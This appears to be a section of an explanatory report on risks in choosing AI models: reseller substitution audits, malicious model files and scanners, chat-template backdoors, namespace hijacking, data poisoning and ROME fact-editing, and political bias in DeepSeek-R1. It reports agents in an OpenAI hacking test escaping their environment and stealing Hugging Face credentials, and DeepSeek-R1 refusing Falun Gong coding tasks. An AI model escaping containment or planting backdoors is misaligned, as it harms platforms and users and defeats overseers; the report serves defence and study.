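API-TAIL still flags some honest hosts. One that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Four of the five Gemma hosts using 4-bit weights failed between 13.5% and 52.5% of audits with long answers, though three of those four also ignored the customer's temperature setting. Results also depend heavily on which settings the auditor lists as legitimate. When the researchers left out repetition penalties, the test flagged Qwen's own developer in 26.9% of short-answer audits. They knew from earlier work that the developer applies such a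 penalty, but another auditor might not know this.

The substitution figures come from simulations that mixed real answers from substitute models with text from the team's own copy of the advertised model. No seller was trying to evade the test. The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so it cannot be used on the closed models that resellers mostly sell.

For closed models, Tian proposes comparing the reseller's replies with fresh ones from the official service. At each turn, the auditor sends the same conversation to the official service four times and ranks all five replies by how closely they resemble the advertised model's writing. An honest reseller's reply is equally likely to take any of the five places, so a single last place is weak evidence of substitution. Four last places in a row would happen by chance in only one of 625 audits. The audited turns are ordinary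 conversation, so they contain no test prompts for the reseller to recognise.

In tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, auditing four turns caught 81% of substitutions with 5.6% false positives, and an audit of Sonnet cost about $0.45. The buyer has to collect the official service's replies at nearly the same time as the replies being tested. When Tian collected them two to four days later, the test flagged 3 of 24 conversations in which no model had been substituted. The buyer also needs access to the official service, which many resellers' customers lack.

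### How much a flag proves

To interpret a flag, a buyer needs to know how often the test is wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured this on six endpoints of their own. Three served the model they advertised, and the other three served GLM-4-9B as GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-flash as Gemini-2.0-flash, and DeepSeek-Chat as DeepSeek-Reasoner. LLMmap had a false-positive rate of 3% and a false-negative rate of 5%. For model equality testing, the rates were 4.67% and 18.67%.

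Model equality testing failed to detect GLM-4-9B substituted for GPT-5 18% of the time, almost as often as it missed the switch between Gemini versions (21%). The researchers suggest that the test misses substitutes whose outputs resemble the advertised model's, such as nearby versions, but the similar miss rates mean this can't be the whole explanation.

Suppose that 10% of endpoints substitute another model, and a buyer tests 1,000 endpoints with LLMmap. The test flags 95 of the 100 that substitute and 27 of the 900 that don't. A flagged endpoint therefore has about a 78% chance (95 of 122) of being one that substitutes. With model equality testing, the chance is about 66%.

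The chance that a flag from LLMmap is right depends heavily on how common substitution is. It is about 24% if 1% of endpoints substitute models, and about 97% if half do. A flag against an anonymous reseller is therefore much more likely to be right than the same flag against a company with little reason to cheat.

Error rates in practice are probably higher than these. The testbed copied the kinds of substitution that LLMmap had reported in the reseller audit, and each substituting endpoint swapped the model on every request. Real honest hosts also use more varied settings. If the false-positive rate were 10% instead of 3%, the chance that a flagged endpoint in the example is substituting models would drop from 78% to 51%. Running a different test on a flagged endpoint helps, but an unusual system prompt could cause false positives on both tests.

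### What a pass covers

The null hypothesis covers every prompt, but a buyer can test only some of them. A seller might pass a test on mathematics while sending legal questions to a different model. Even on the tested prompts, a pass may only mean that the sample was too small. On AIME 2025, model equality testing found no significant difference between Google's API and reseller A's Gemini-2.5-pro despite a 40-point gap in their scores, probably because the benchmark has only 30 questions. The test did find a significant difference on GPQA.

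Sample size would limit even a perfect test. A buyer who could recognise every substituted answer might still find none in 200 if the seller were diverting 1.5% of requests to another model. This would happen about one time in twenty.

An endpoint that passes once may not pass later, because a reseller can change suppliers overnight or substitute another model only at busy times. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a few test questions, mixed in with ordinary work, every day or every few thousand requests. The official model can also change, so an endpoint that serves it may fail a test based on old reference answers. Tian advises rerunning the whole comparison if the provider updates the model during an audit.

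## Model files, repositories and undeclared base models

A buyer who downloads a model and runs it in-house controls the endpoint, so no provider can swap the model between requests. The buyer still has to trust the files, the account that uploaded them and the site that stores them. Hugging Face, the most popular of these sites, hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026).

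### What a download contains

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder that keeps a history of its changes. The weights take up most of the space. A configuration file gives the model's dimensions, such as its number of layers, and a tokenizer splits text into tokens and converts them to numbers. A chat template puts the system prompt and the conversation into the format the model learned in training. Small errors in that format can make tool calls fail, as happened with Kimi K2 on vLLM.

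Some repositories also contain Python code, because a new model design may need components that the standard software lacks. Siddiq and colleagues give DeepSeek-R1 as an example. If a developer loads such a model with the setting "trust_remote_code" switched on, the author's code can run with the developer's permissions. The researchers analysed about 45,000 repositories with custom code across five model-sharing sites.

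The weights file can also run code if it uses pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object. One instruction finds a function by name in a Python library, and another calls it. An ordinary checkpoint uses these instructions to rebuild large grids of numbers, but a malicious one can use them to call a function that runs system commands. The commands run while the file is loading, before anyone queries the model.

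The safetensors format stores only a model's weights and a description of how to arrange them. It contains no instructions to execute, so loading it can't run code, as the security blog Hive Security explains. This solves pickle's problem but doesn't protect against other files in the repository, which may include a malicious Python script. The format also doesn't affect what the model has learned, so weights altered to make the model produce false statements load just as safely as the originals.

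The chat template is usually a small program that runs at every request, but it is easy to overlook because it looks like a formatting file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes altered templates that add hidden instructions when a certain phrase appears in the prompt and otherwise behave normally. Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag them. *BadTemplate* (2026) tests a similar attack on six open and three closed models. The attacker doesn't change the weights, so a buyer who checks only the hash of the weights would not detect the change to the template.

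Chat templates are short enough to read. In April 2026, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* counted 3,130 distinct ones across roughly 180,000 repositories that use GGUF, a common file format for compressed models. A hosting site could plausibly review them all, or warn users when a copy's template differs from the original developer's.

### Malicious files and the scanners that look for them

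Known malicious models are rare. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, cite two earlier searches of Hugging Face. The MalHug search found 91 malicious models among about 760,000, or roughly one in 8,000, and a search using the ModelTracer tool found 14 among 12,793, or about one in 900. The searches used different tools and samples, and each could count only the malicious models its tool detected, so neither gives a reliable rate for the whole site.

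Pradhan and colleagues then tested the scanners. They inserted malicious code into ordinary models in three ways, making 1,000 files with each method, and compared the scanners' results on these files with their results on 3,000 popular models that the researchers presumed harmless.

| Tool | Malicious models flagged, of 3,000 | Harmless models flagged, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 |
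| ModelScan | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 2,681 | 0 |

PickleScan and ModelScan look for functions on a list of known dangers, but the researchers used functions that were not listed. Fickling flagged every malicious model but also 94% of the harmless ones, so its warnings are almost useless. ModelTracer, which loads the model and records what the computer does, performed best, but it takes more computing power and needs an isolated machine.

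PyTorch, which many developers use to load checkpoints, has a restricted loader that is on by default and permits only functions on an approved list. It stopped every attack of two types but only 39 of the 1,000 attacks of a third type, which requires the victim to install a tampered software package first. Just 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories came with a list of packages to install, so a careful user might find a request to install one unusual. The loader also rejects some legitimate models, whose creators may tell users to switch it off.

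These results come from attacks built to evade scanners, so they understate how well the tools detect cruder attacks. PickleScan caught all five examples of an older attack that hides one pickle inside another. But on Hugging Face, none of the five scanners flagged the researchers' sample of the third type.

ModelTracer raised no false alarms on 3,000 harmless models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about one in 1,000. At that rate, if one model in 900 is malicious, up to half of ModelTracer's warnings could be wrong. The harmless models had already passed Hugging Face's own scans, which probably made them easier to clear.

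### When a model's name changes hands

Software usually refers to a model by its author and name, such as "AIOrg/Translator_v1". Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025) that when an author deletes their Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account name again and upload a different model under the old identifier.

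If an owner deletes an account without moving its models, programs that request those models get an error, which may alert somebody. A transfer is harder to notice. Suppose one company buys another, moves its models to a new account and deletes the old one. Programs keep working because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location. If a stranger then registers the old name and recreates a model's path, the redirect stops and the same code fetches the stranger's model.

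The researchers tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. Both still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. On each service, the researchers took over the name of one deleted account, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them, and gained access to the environment that ran it. They removed the code afterwards. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim, and several such models on Kaggle, Google's data-science site.

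Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day and blocks the deployment of models whose authors' accounts no longer exist. The scan could miss a name that a stranger registers again between checks, because the account would appear to exist. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they describe no specific fix at either company and wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained. Hugging Face could prevent this reuse by permanently retiring the names of deleted accounts. Until then, developers can protect themselves by requesting an exact revision of a model, which the stranger's repository would not contain.

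An attacker may be able to impersonate a publisher without using its real name. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) describes a repository that posed as OpenAI's and spread malware that stole passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The headline gives 244,000 victims, but that figure may be a count of downloads, which can include repeated and automated downloads.

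### What a derived model inherits

A genuine model file from a genuine account can still have an incomplete record of its origins. Uploaders can name the base model in a tag, but whether the tag is accurate depends on them.

A fine-tuned model keeps much of what its base learned, including its errors and biases. Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them, and the merged model can inherit defects and licence conditions from each. Compression lowers the precision of the weights or sets some of them to zero. It can weaken one model and barely affect another, as Cai and colleagues showed with 8-bit copies of Llama-3.

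Distillation doesn't copy the original model's weights, but the new model can still pick up the original's mistakes and mannerisms. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tends to call itself ChatGPT. Distillation could explain this, but so could training on the large amount of ChatGPT text on the web.

A model loses safety behaviour more easily than knowledge. Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can unintentionally weaken those refusals. A company that fine-tunes a model therefore can't rely on the original developer's safety tests and has to run its own.

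The licence terms for a model's weights commonly apply to modified copies too. If an uploader doesn't name the base model, later users may break a condition they have never seen. It is less clear whether the terms apply to distilled models, which contain none of the original weights.

### Testing whether one model comes from another

Models trained separately from scratch start with different random weights, so their final weights have little in common even if their designs match. A fine-tuned model starts with its base model's weights and usually stays close to them. An investigator with both sets of weights can look for that resemblance.

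*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) uses the four grids of numbers in each layer's attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates words to one another. For each grid M in layer l, it calculates the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the numbers are:

σ_l = std(M_l).

This gives a sequence of values from the first layer to the last. The method rescales the sequence and compares its shape with that of the suspect model's sequence. Suppose the values for three layers are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.025 in one model and 0.04, 0.06 and 0.05 in another. The second model's values are twice as large, but the pattern is the same, which suggests shared ancestry. The method assumes that unrelated models have different patterns, but two teams that use the same design and similar training methods might produce similar ones.

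A false match could lead to a public accusation of copying. *modelDNA* (2026), a test based on samples of the weights, calls this its defamation risk and requires zero false positives on independently trained models with the same design. On a set of artificial models, it met that standard and separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly. Its documentation describes such synthetic tests as a minimum requirement rather than a claim about performance.

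The project also assembled a benchmark of 15 real models from six families, using developers' own documents to establish their parentage. Thirteen serve as known descendants, and 107 mismatched pairs serve as negatives. The benchmark is too small to establish a very low error rate. Even a test with a perfect score could miss one descendant in five or wrongly match nearly 3% of unrelated pairs when used on other models.

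*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) covers harsher changes, including the removal of up to 70% of a model's weights, but its language models have only about 30 million weights, far fewer than commercial ones. The paper counts a distilled model as unrelated to its teacher. This is correct for a test of inherited weights, but a buyer worried about inherited errors would also want to know about the teacher.

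An investigator without access to the weights can examine only the model's answers. *RAFP* (2025) searches for very unusual prompts to which the base model reliably gives a particular response, then tries them on the suspect model. This assumes that further training mostly changes how a model handles ordinary text and leaves its responses to such prompts unchanged.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows how uncertain such evidence can be. Its method compares the first token that models produce and assigns each model to the family of its nearest match. It was right for 59.5% of 163 models, compared with 18.4% by chance. Every model it assigned to GLM belonged there, but 30% of those it assigned to GPT did not. Models in the same family also don't necessarily descend from one another, since a developer can train each new release from scratch.

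### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, released its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without naming a base model in the announcement. Users then noticed references to Kimi, Moonshot AI's family of models. One identifier in Cursor's API contained "kimi-k2p5-rl", apparently short for Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers.

Cursor confirmed that it built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to produce the final model. Moonshot supported Cursor's account and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a hosting company.

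Cursor has since put the connection in writing. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, trained it further on code-heavy data, and then applied reinforcement learning in realistic coding sessions. In its announcement of Composer 2.5, Cursor said that the new model came from the same Kimi checkpoint.

If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used three times as much computing power on the extra training as Moonshot used on the base model. That is a good reason to call Composer 2 more than a relabelled Kimi, but the figure doesn't measure how much of Kimi's knowledge, or how many of its faults, remained.

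Kimi K2.5's licence requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the Kimi name prominently. Cursor's launch announcement didn't mention Kimi. That omission alone doesn't establish a breach, because a separate commercial agreement can set different terms, and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, publicly called Cursor's use of the model authorised.

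The tests in the previous section would not have exposed any of this. Customers who chose Composer 2 did get that model, so the endpoint had provenance integrity even though the model's published history was incomplete. They could not run the stronger ancestry tests because they had no access to the weights. Testing the model's answers might have pointed to Kimi as the base model, but hardly with enough certainty to contradict the seller.

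Before the disclosure, a company that had found a flaw in Kimi K2.5 had no reason to look for it in Composer 2, and a company with rules about models from Chinese developers couldn't have known to apply them to it. Rush reports that Composer 2 scored 37% higher than Composer 1.5 on Cursor's own benchmark, but a buyer who didn't know the base model wouldn't have known to ask how much of that gain came from Moonshot's work. Even customers who knew the base model wouldn't have known from that where their code was going, because a model's origin doesn't determine where it runs.

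### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Even careful checks of a model's name and history depend on the site that stores the model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the agents obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

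Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are apps that users host on the site. It also said the company had verified its own software as clean. This is reassuring, but weaker than a statement that the company had compared every stored model with an earlier copy. Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July, four days before OpenAI told the company that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible for the incident.

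Hugging Face released a more detailed timeline on 27 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises it and notes that the agents had obtained write permissions, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped. That finding concerns the company's own code, so the conclusion about users' models still rests mainly on the 16 July statement.

Tampering can be harder to detect when the attacker uses stolen user credentials. OpenAI reports that one agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Anyone with such a credential can upload new versions of the models the account controls. To the site and its users, this would look like a normal update by the owner, so a search for signs of a break-in could miss it.

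The agents were apparently looking for answers to their test. An intruder who wanted to alter a popular model could do far more damage with the same access, because cloud catalogues and open-source projects draw on the same repositories. A model downloaded from Vertex AI or Azure may therefore not be independent of the copy on Hugging Face. Buyers who recorded a model's hash before July can check whether the file has changed since, without relying on Hugging Face's investigation, but those who always download the latest version have nothing to compare it with.

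## Factual errors that come with the chosen model

A buyer who receives the exact model offered, in an untampered file, can still get false answers. Every language model sometimes hallucinates, meaning it produces a false statement as fluently as a true one. Models differ in how often they do this and how often they answer "I don't know", so the pattern of errors depends on which model the buyer chooses.

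### Right, wrong and declined

A test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that separates wrong answers from declined ones. The team, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A model that declines every question scores zero, and a model that is wrong more often than right scores below zero.

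The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

*OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5, calculated only over the questions the model didn't answer correctly. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 86% of the other 43%, or about 37% of all questions.

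The table applies the same arithmetic to other models. The bottom two rows use Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions most models could already answer, so they cannot be compared with the rows above.

| Model | Benchmark version | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Original | 56% | 39% | 5% |
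| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Original | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are only two points apart in accuracy, but GPT-5.5 gave about 15 more wrong answers per hundred questions. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed that difference.

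Choosing between the two newer models is harder. Claude Fable 5.1 gives about nine more correct answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. If declining to answer neither helps nor harms, Fable is better only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct one does good. Someone who checks every answer anyway might accept that trade, but a pharmacist probably wouldn't.

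These questions are deliberately hard, so error rates in everyday use should be lower. There is little sign that developers have distorted the results by training their models on the published questions. Artificial Analysis found that average scores across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between public and private questions.

Models also differ in how they respond to questions that have no answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on terms and entities that don't exist. Gemma 3 gave a made-up answer 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 7.3%. Across the six main models, the rate was 33.4% for questions about what a concept meant but 16.2% for questions about whether it existed. A user who suspects a term is invented can therefore reduce this risk by first asking whether it exists. The models that declined most often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones,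 so some of their reliability came with fewer useful answers.

All these figures assume that the endpoint runs the named model properly.

### Knowledge cut-offs and version changes

A model's knowledge cut-off is the date at which its training data ends. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* gives January 2025 as the cut-off for Gemini 3 Pro. Google released the model that November, when it was already ten months out of date. If a regulator had withdrawn a drug during those months, the model could still recommend it, based on sources that were accurate when written. A fine-tuned model largely keeps its base model's cut-off, even if it is released much later.

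Web search can fill gaps in a model's knowledge. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that models with web search were 60% to 84% accurate on a set of factual tests from Google, and that all of them did much better than from memory alone. Whether a model can search depends on the harness or the provider, so the same weights may give a current answer in one product and an outdated one in another.

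The model can also change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek, for example, has served several successive models under the API name "deepseek-chat". A developer who uses such a name gets each new model without changing any code, and may not notice.

A new version of a model can change the pattern of errors even if accuracy barely changes. Between Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, accuracy fell by one point, while wrong answers fell from about 39% to 22% of the questions. But the share of declined or partly right answers rose from 5% to 23%, so software written to expect a full answer every time could fail more often. OpenAI's more recent change was larger. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a four-point gain in accuracy. Tests of one version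 are a poor guide to how often the next will be wrong, so a company needs to repeat them after each change.

### PoisonGPT and the editing of a single fact

Someone who can alter a model's weights can also plant an error. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin of the French company Mithril Security describe how they did this in 2023 to GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They edited the model to say that Yuri Gagarin, rather than Neil Armstrong, was the first person to set foot on the Moon. It answered other questions much as before.

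They used a published method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. Part of each layer in a language model multiplies a list of numbers x, which represents the text so far, by a grid of weights W. The method adds a small correction to one such grid:

W′ = W + uvᵀ, so W′x = Wx + (v·x)u.

The quantity v·x measures how closely the text matches the chosen subject. For most prompts it is close to zero, and the layer's output hardly changes. For a prompt about the first man on the Moon it is large, and the correction u pushes the model towards the new answer. Questions on closely related subjects can also produce a large v·x.

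Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI. They then ran the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a test of whether models recognise hateful statements, and accuracy differed by 0.1%. They concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit.

ToxiGen is a weak test of that conclusion because it doesn't cover Moon landings, and they reported no other benchmark. The reasoning is still sound, because even if a general-knowledge exam had one question on the subject among 1,000, a wrong answer would lower the score by only 0.1 percentage points. To find the error, a tester would have to know which fact to ask about.

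*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that altering 1.1% of a model's weights inserted false biomedical facts while preserving its performance on other biomedical tasks. The paper validates the method on 1,025 such facts.

PoisonGPT probably misled very few people. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the lookalike page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI. In the same report, Huynh called the model an educational example with little impact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the two employees disclosed what they had done. Mithril was developing a product to certify where models come from, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the problem.

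A buyer could have exposed this edit by comparing the file's hash with that of EleutherAI's own copy.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can't change the weights directly may still influence what the model learns. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Placing harmful documents in that text is called data poisoning.

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) simulated such an attack on The Pile, a popular public training set. The researchers replaced some of its text with medical misinformation, trained models on the altered set and compared their answers with those of models trained on the clean version. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens was enough to make a model more likely to repeat medical errors. In one run, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with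 about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, which cost about $5 to generate, and harmful content in the model's output rose by a modest 4.8%. The poisoned models matched the clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

The team also proposed a defence that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical terms. The defence doesn't require access to the weights or the training data, so a hospital could apply it to a model it rents. It can only check claims about relationships the database covers.

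Some subjects are probably easier to poison than others. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile and found that depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common, while specific drug names were among the rarest. There are fewer accurate documents to counter a false claim about a rarely mentioned drug.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how the size of the training set affects a poisoning attack. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be about 155,000 documents for the largest model in this experiment.

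The attack was a backdoor, which leaves a model's behaviour normal until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in the prompt. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A successful attack would make the model produce gibberish whenever the prompt contained the trigger. The experiment therefore did not test false beliefs or misinformation.

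Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They gave larger models proportionally more clean text and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger indicated noticeably damaged text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

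| Model size | Share of training tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 0.0035% | Gibberish after the trigger |
| 13 billion weights | 0.00016% | Gibberish after the trigger |

The same pattern appeared when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

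Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, since a larger training set gives an attacker more places to insert the same number of documents. Their results support this for models of up to 13 billion weights, but the leading commercial models are far larger. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

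It is uncertain whether the near-constant number also applies to false facts. A trigger phrase is rare or absent in the clean text, so nothing there contradicts the poisoned documents. Many accurate documents contradict a false claim about vaccines, however, and their number grows with the training set. If success depends on the poisoned share of the data, an attacker would need about 40,000 articles like those in the vaccine experiment to poison a set of two trillion tokens. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents, 2,000 might be enough. Neither experiment settles this, because Alber and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the training set's size and Souly and colleagues did not test false facts.

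An attacker must also get the documents past the developer's filters. Pages that end in hundreds of random tokens should be fairly easy to remove, but well-written medical misinformation reads like any other article.

### Text published for chatbots to repeat

Propagandists may already be trying something similar on the open web. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish huge quantities of pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suggested in early 2025 that the sites are meant more for AI models than for human readers, and called the practice "LLM grooming".

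How well this works is disputed. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers. That August, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review), Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found disinformation in only 5% of the answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%. They attribute the problem mainly to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so that a search turns up whatever is left.

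The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard used only claims that the network was known to promote, and some of its prompts were leading or imitated a person trying to produce propaganda. Its 33% is therefore a poor estimate of what an ordinary user would see, though it shows that the chatbots often failed under such prompts. NewsGuard also sells data to AI companies, so it has an interest in a high figure. The lower figure comes from only four chatbots and a short list of questions. Both studies tested models that their developers have since replaced.

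A link to a Pravda site in a chatbot's answer doesn't show that the site influenced the model's training. The chatbot may have found the page through a web search, in which case the false claim didn't come from the weights. The distinction matters because a harness can immediately block an unreliable site from its search results, but a falsehood learned in training stays until the developer retrains or edits the model. Blocking sites also doesn't stop false text from reaching the prompt another way, such as through a malicious skill.

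Search reduces errors most on recent events that reliable outlets have covered well, but it can also introduce errors. On an obscure subject where a propaganda site is one of the few sources, a model that might have declined to answer without search could instead repeat the site's claim and cite it as evidence.

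## Bias that comes with the chosen model

Bias here means that a model's output differs systematically by group, viewpoint or topic. A model that gets dates wrong at random is inaccurate but not biased, because its errors don't depend on the subject. A tester can look for bias by changing one detail of a prompt, such as the name on a job application, and leaving the rest alone. If the answers shift consistently with that detail, the model is biased, even if no single answer is false.

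### Three places where bias enters

If most of the training text on a subject leans one way, the model tends to lean the same way. Developers can add more bias in post-training, when they teach the model how to answer and what to refuse. Ozerov (2026) notes in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* that companies in China have to follow content rules, some of which cover political topics.

The host can also add bias without changing the weights, by filtering answers or inserting hidden instructions. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

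A buyer can partly separate these causes by asking the same questions of the same model in different places. The table shows where a bias should appear if it has only one cause.

| Cause | Base checkpoint, run locally | Finished checkpoint, run locally | Maker's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Biased | Biased | Biased |
| Post-training | Not biased | Biased | Biased |
| Host's filter or instructions | Not biased | Not biased | Biased |

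In practice the causes overlap, since post-training can also hide a bias that came from the data. A base checkpoint tends to continue a text rather than answer a question, so its results are hard to compare with the others. The local copy needs the right prompt format and settings, or the tester may mistake a serving fault for a filter. With closed models, buyers can test only the last column.

### Political words and insecure code

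CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a less obvious bias, in which political words in a prompt seemed to affect the security of the code the model wrote. The company tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025. It ran the full 671-billion-weight model itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not have affected the results.

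The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined them with 121 settings. Most settings added a phrase irrelevant to the task to the system prompt, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model then scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

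In a follow-up, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. It built a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but never wrote the code that checks who is logged in, so anyone could open that page and read users' data. Every time the researchers repeated the test, the site had severe flaws. Sites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

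The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. Its visible reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. Because CrowdStrike ran the bare weights, the refusals must have come from the model and not from a host's filter.

The refusals are stronger evidence than the insecure code. Each setting produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure corresponds to about 68 vulnerable answers, compared with 48 without the phrase. If the answers were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Across 120 comparisons, we would expect three or four such gaps even if no phrase had any effect. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet all led to significantly less secure code, which would be harder to attribute to chance.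 But it gives no separate rates for them and doesn't say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

The Tibet prompt also added both Tibet and an industrial control system. A model might write different code for an industrial control system regardless of location, so the right comparison is with a prompt that describes the same system but doesn't mention Tibet. CrowdStrike tested such a setting but doesn't report the result.

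The scoring is less of a worry. CrowdStrike checked its automated judge against a person's labels for 85 answers, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Errors that fell equally on both groups would shrink a real gap. Scoring errors could create a false gap only if the judge wrongly flagged code more often when it mentioned Tibet.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party line taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association affected unrelated work. It compares this to emergent misalignment, an effect seen in other experiments, where training a model on one narrow bad habit makes it behave badly in general. The company presents this as a possibility and did not test it. FDD, a Washington think tank, suggests the opposite in the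 headline of its 2025 piece, *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias*.

CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about insecure code. But it published its full list of phrases, and the model's weights are public, so others could repeat most of the experiment. Nobody seems to have published a repeat on a newer DeepSeek model, and current versions may behave differently.

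### The US government's evaluations

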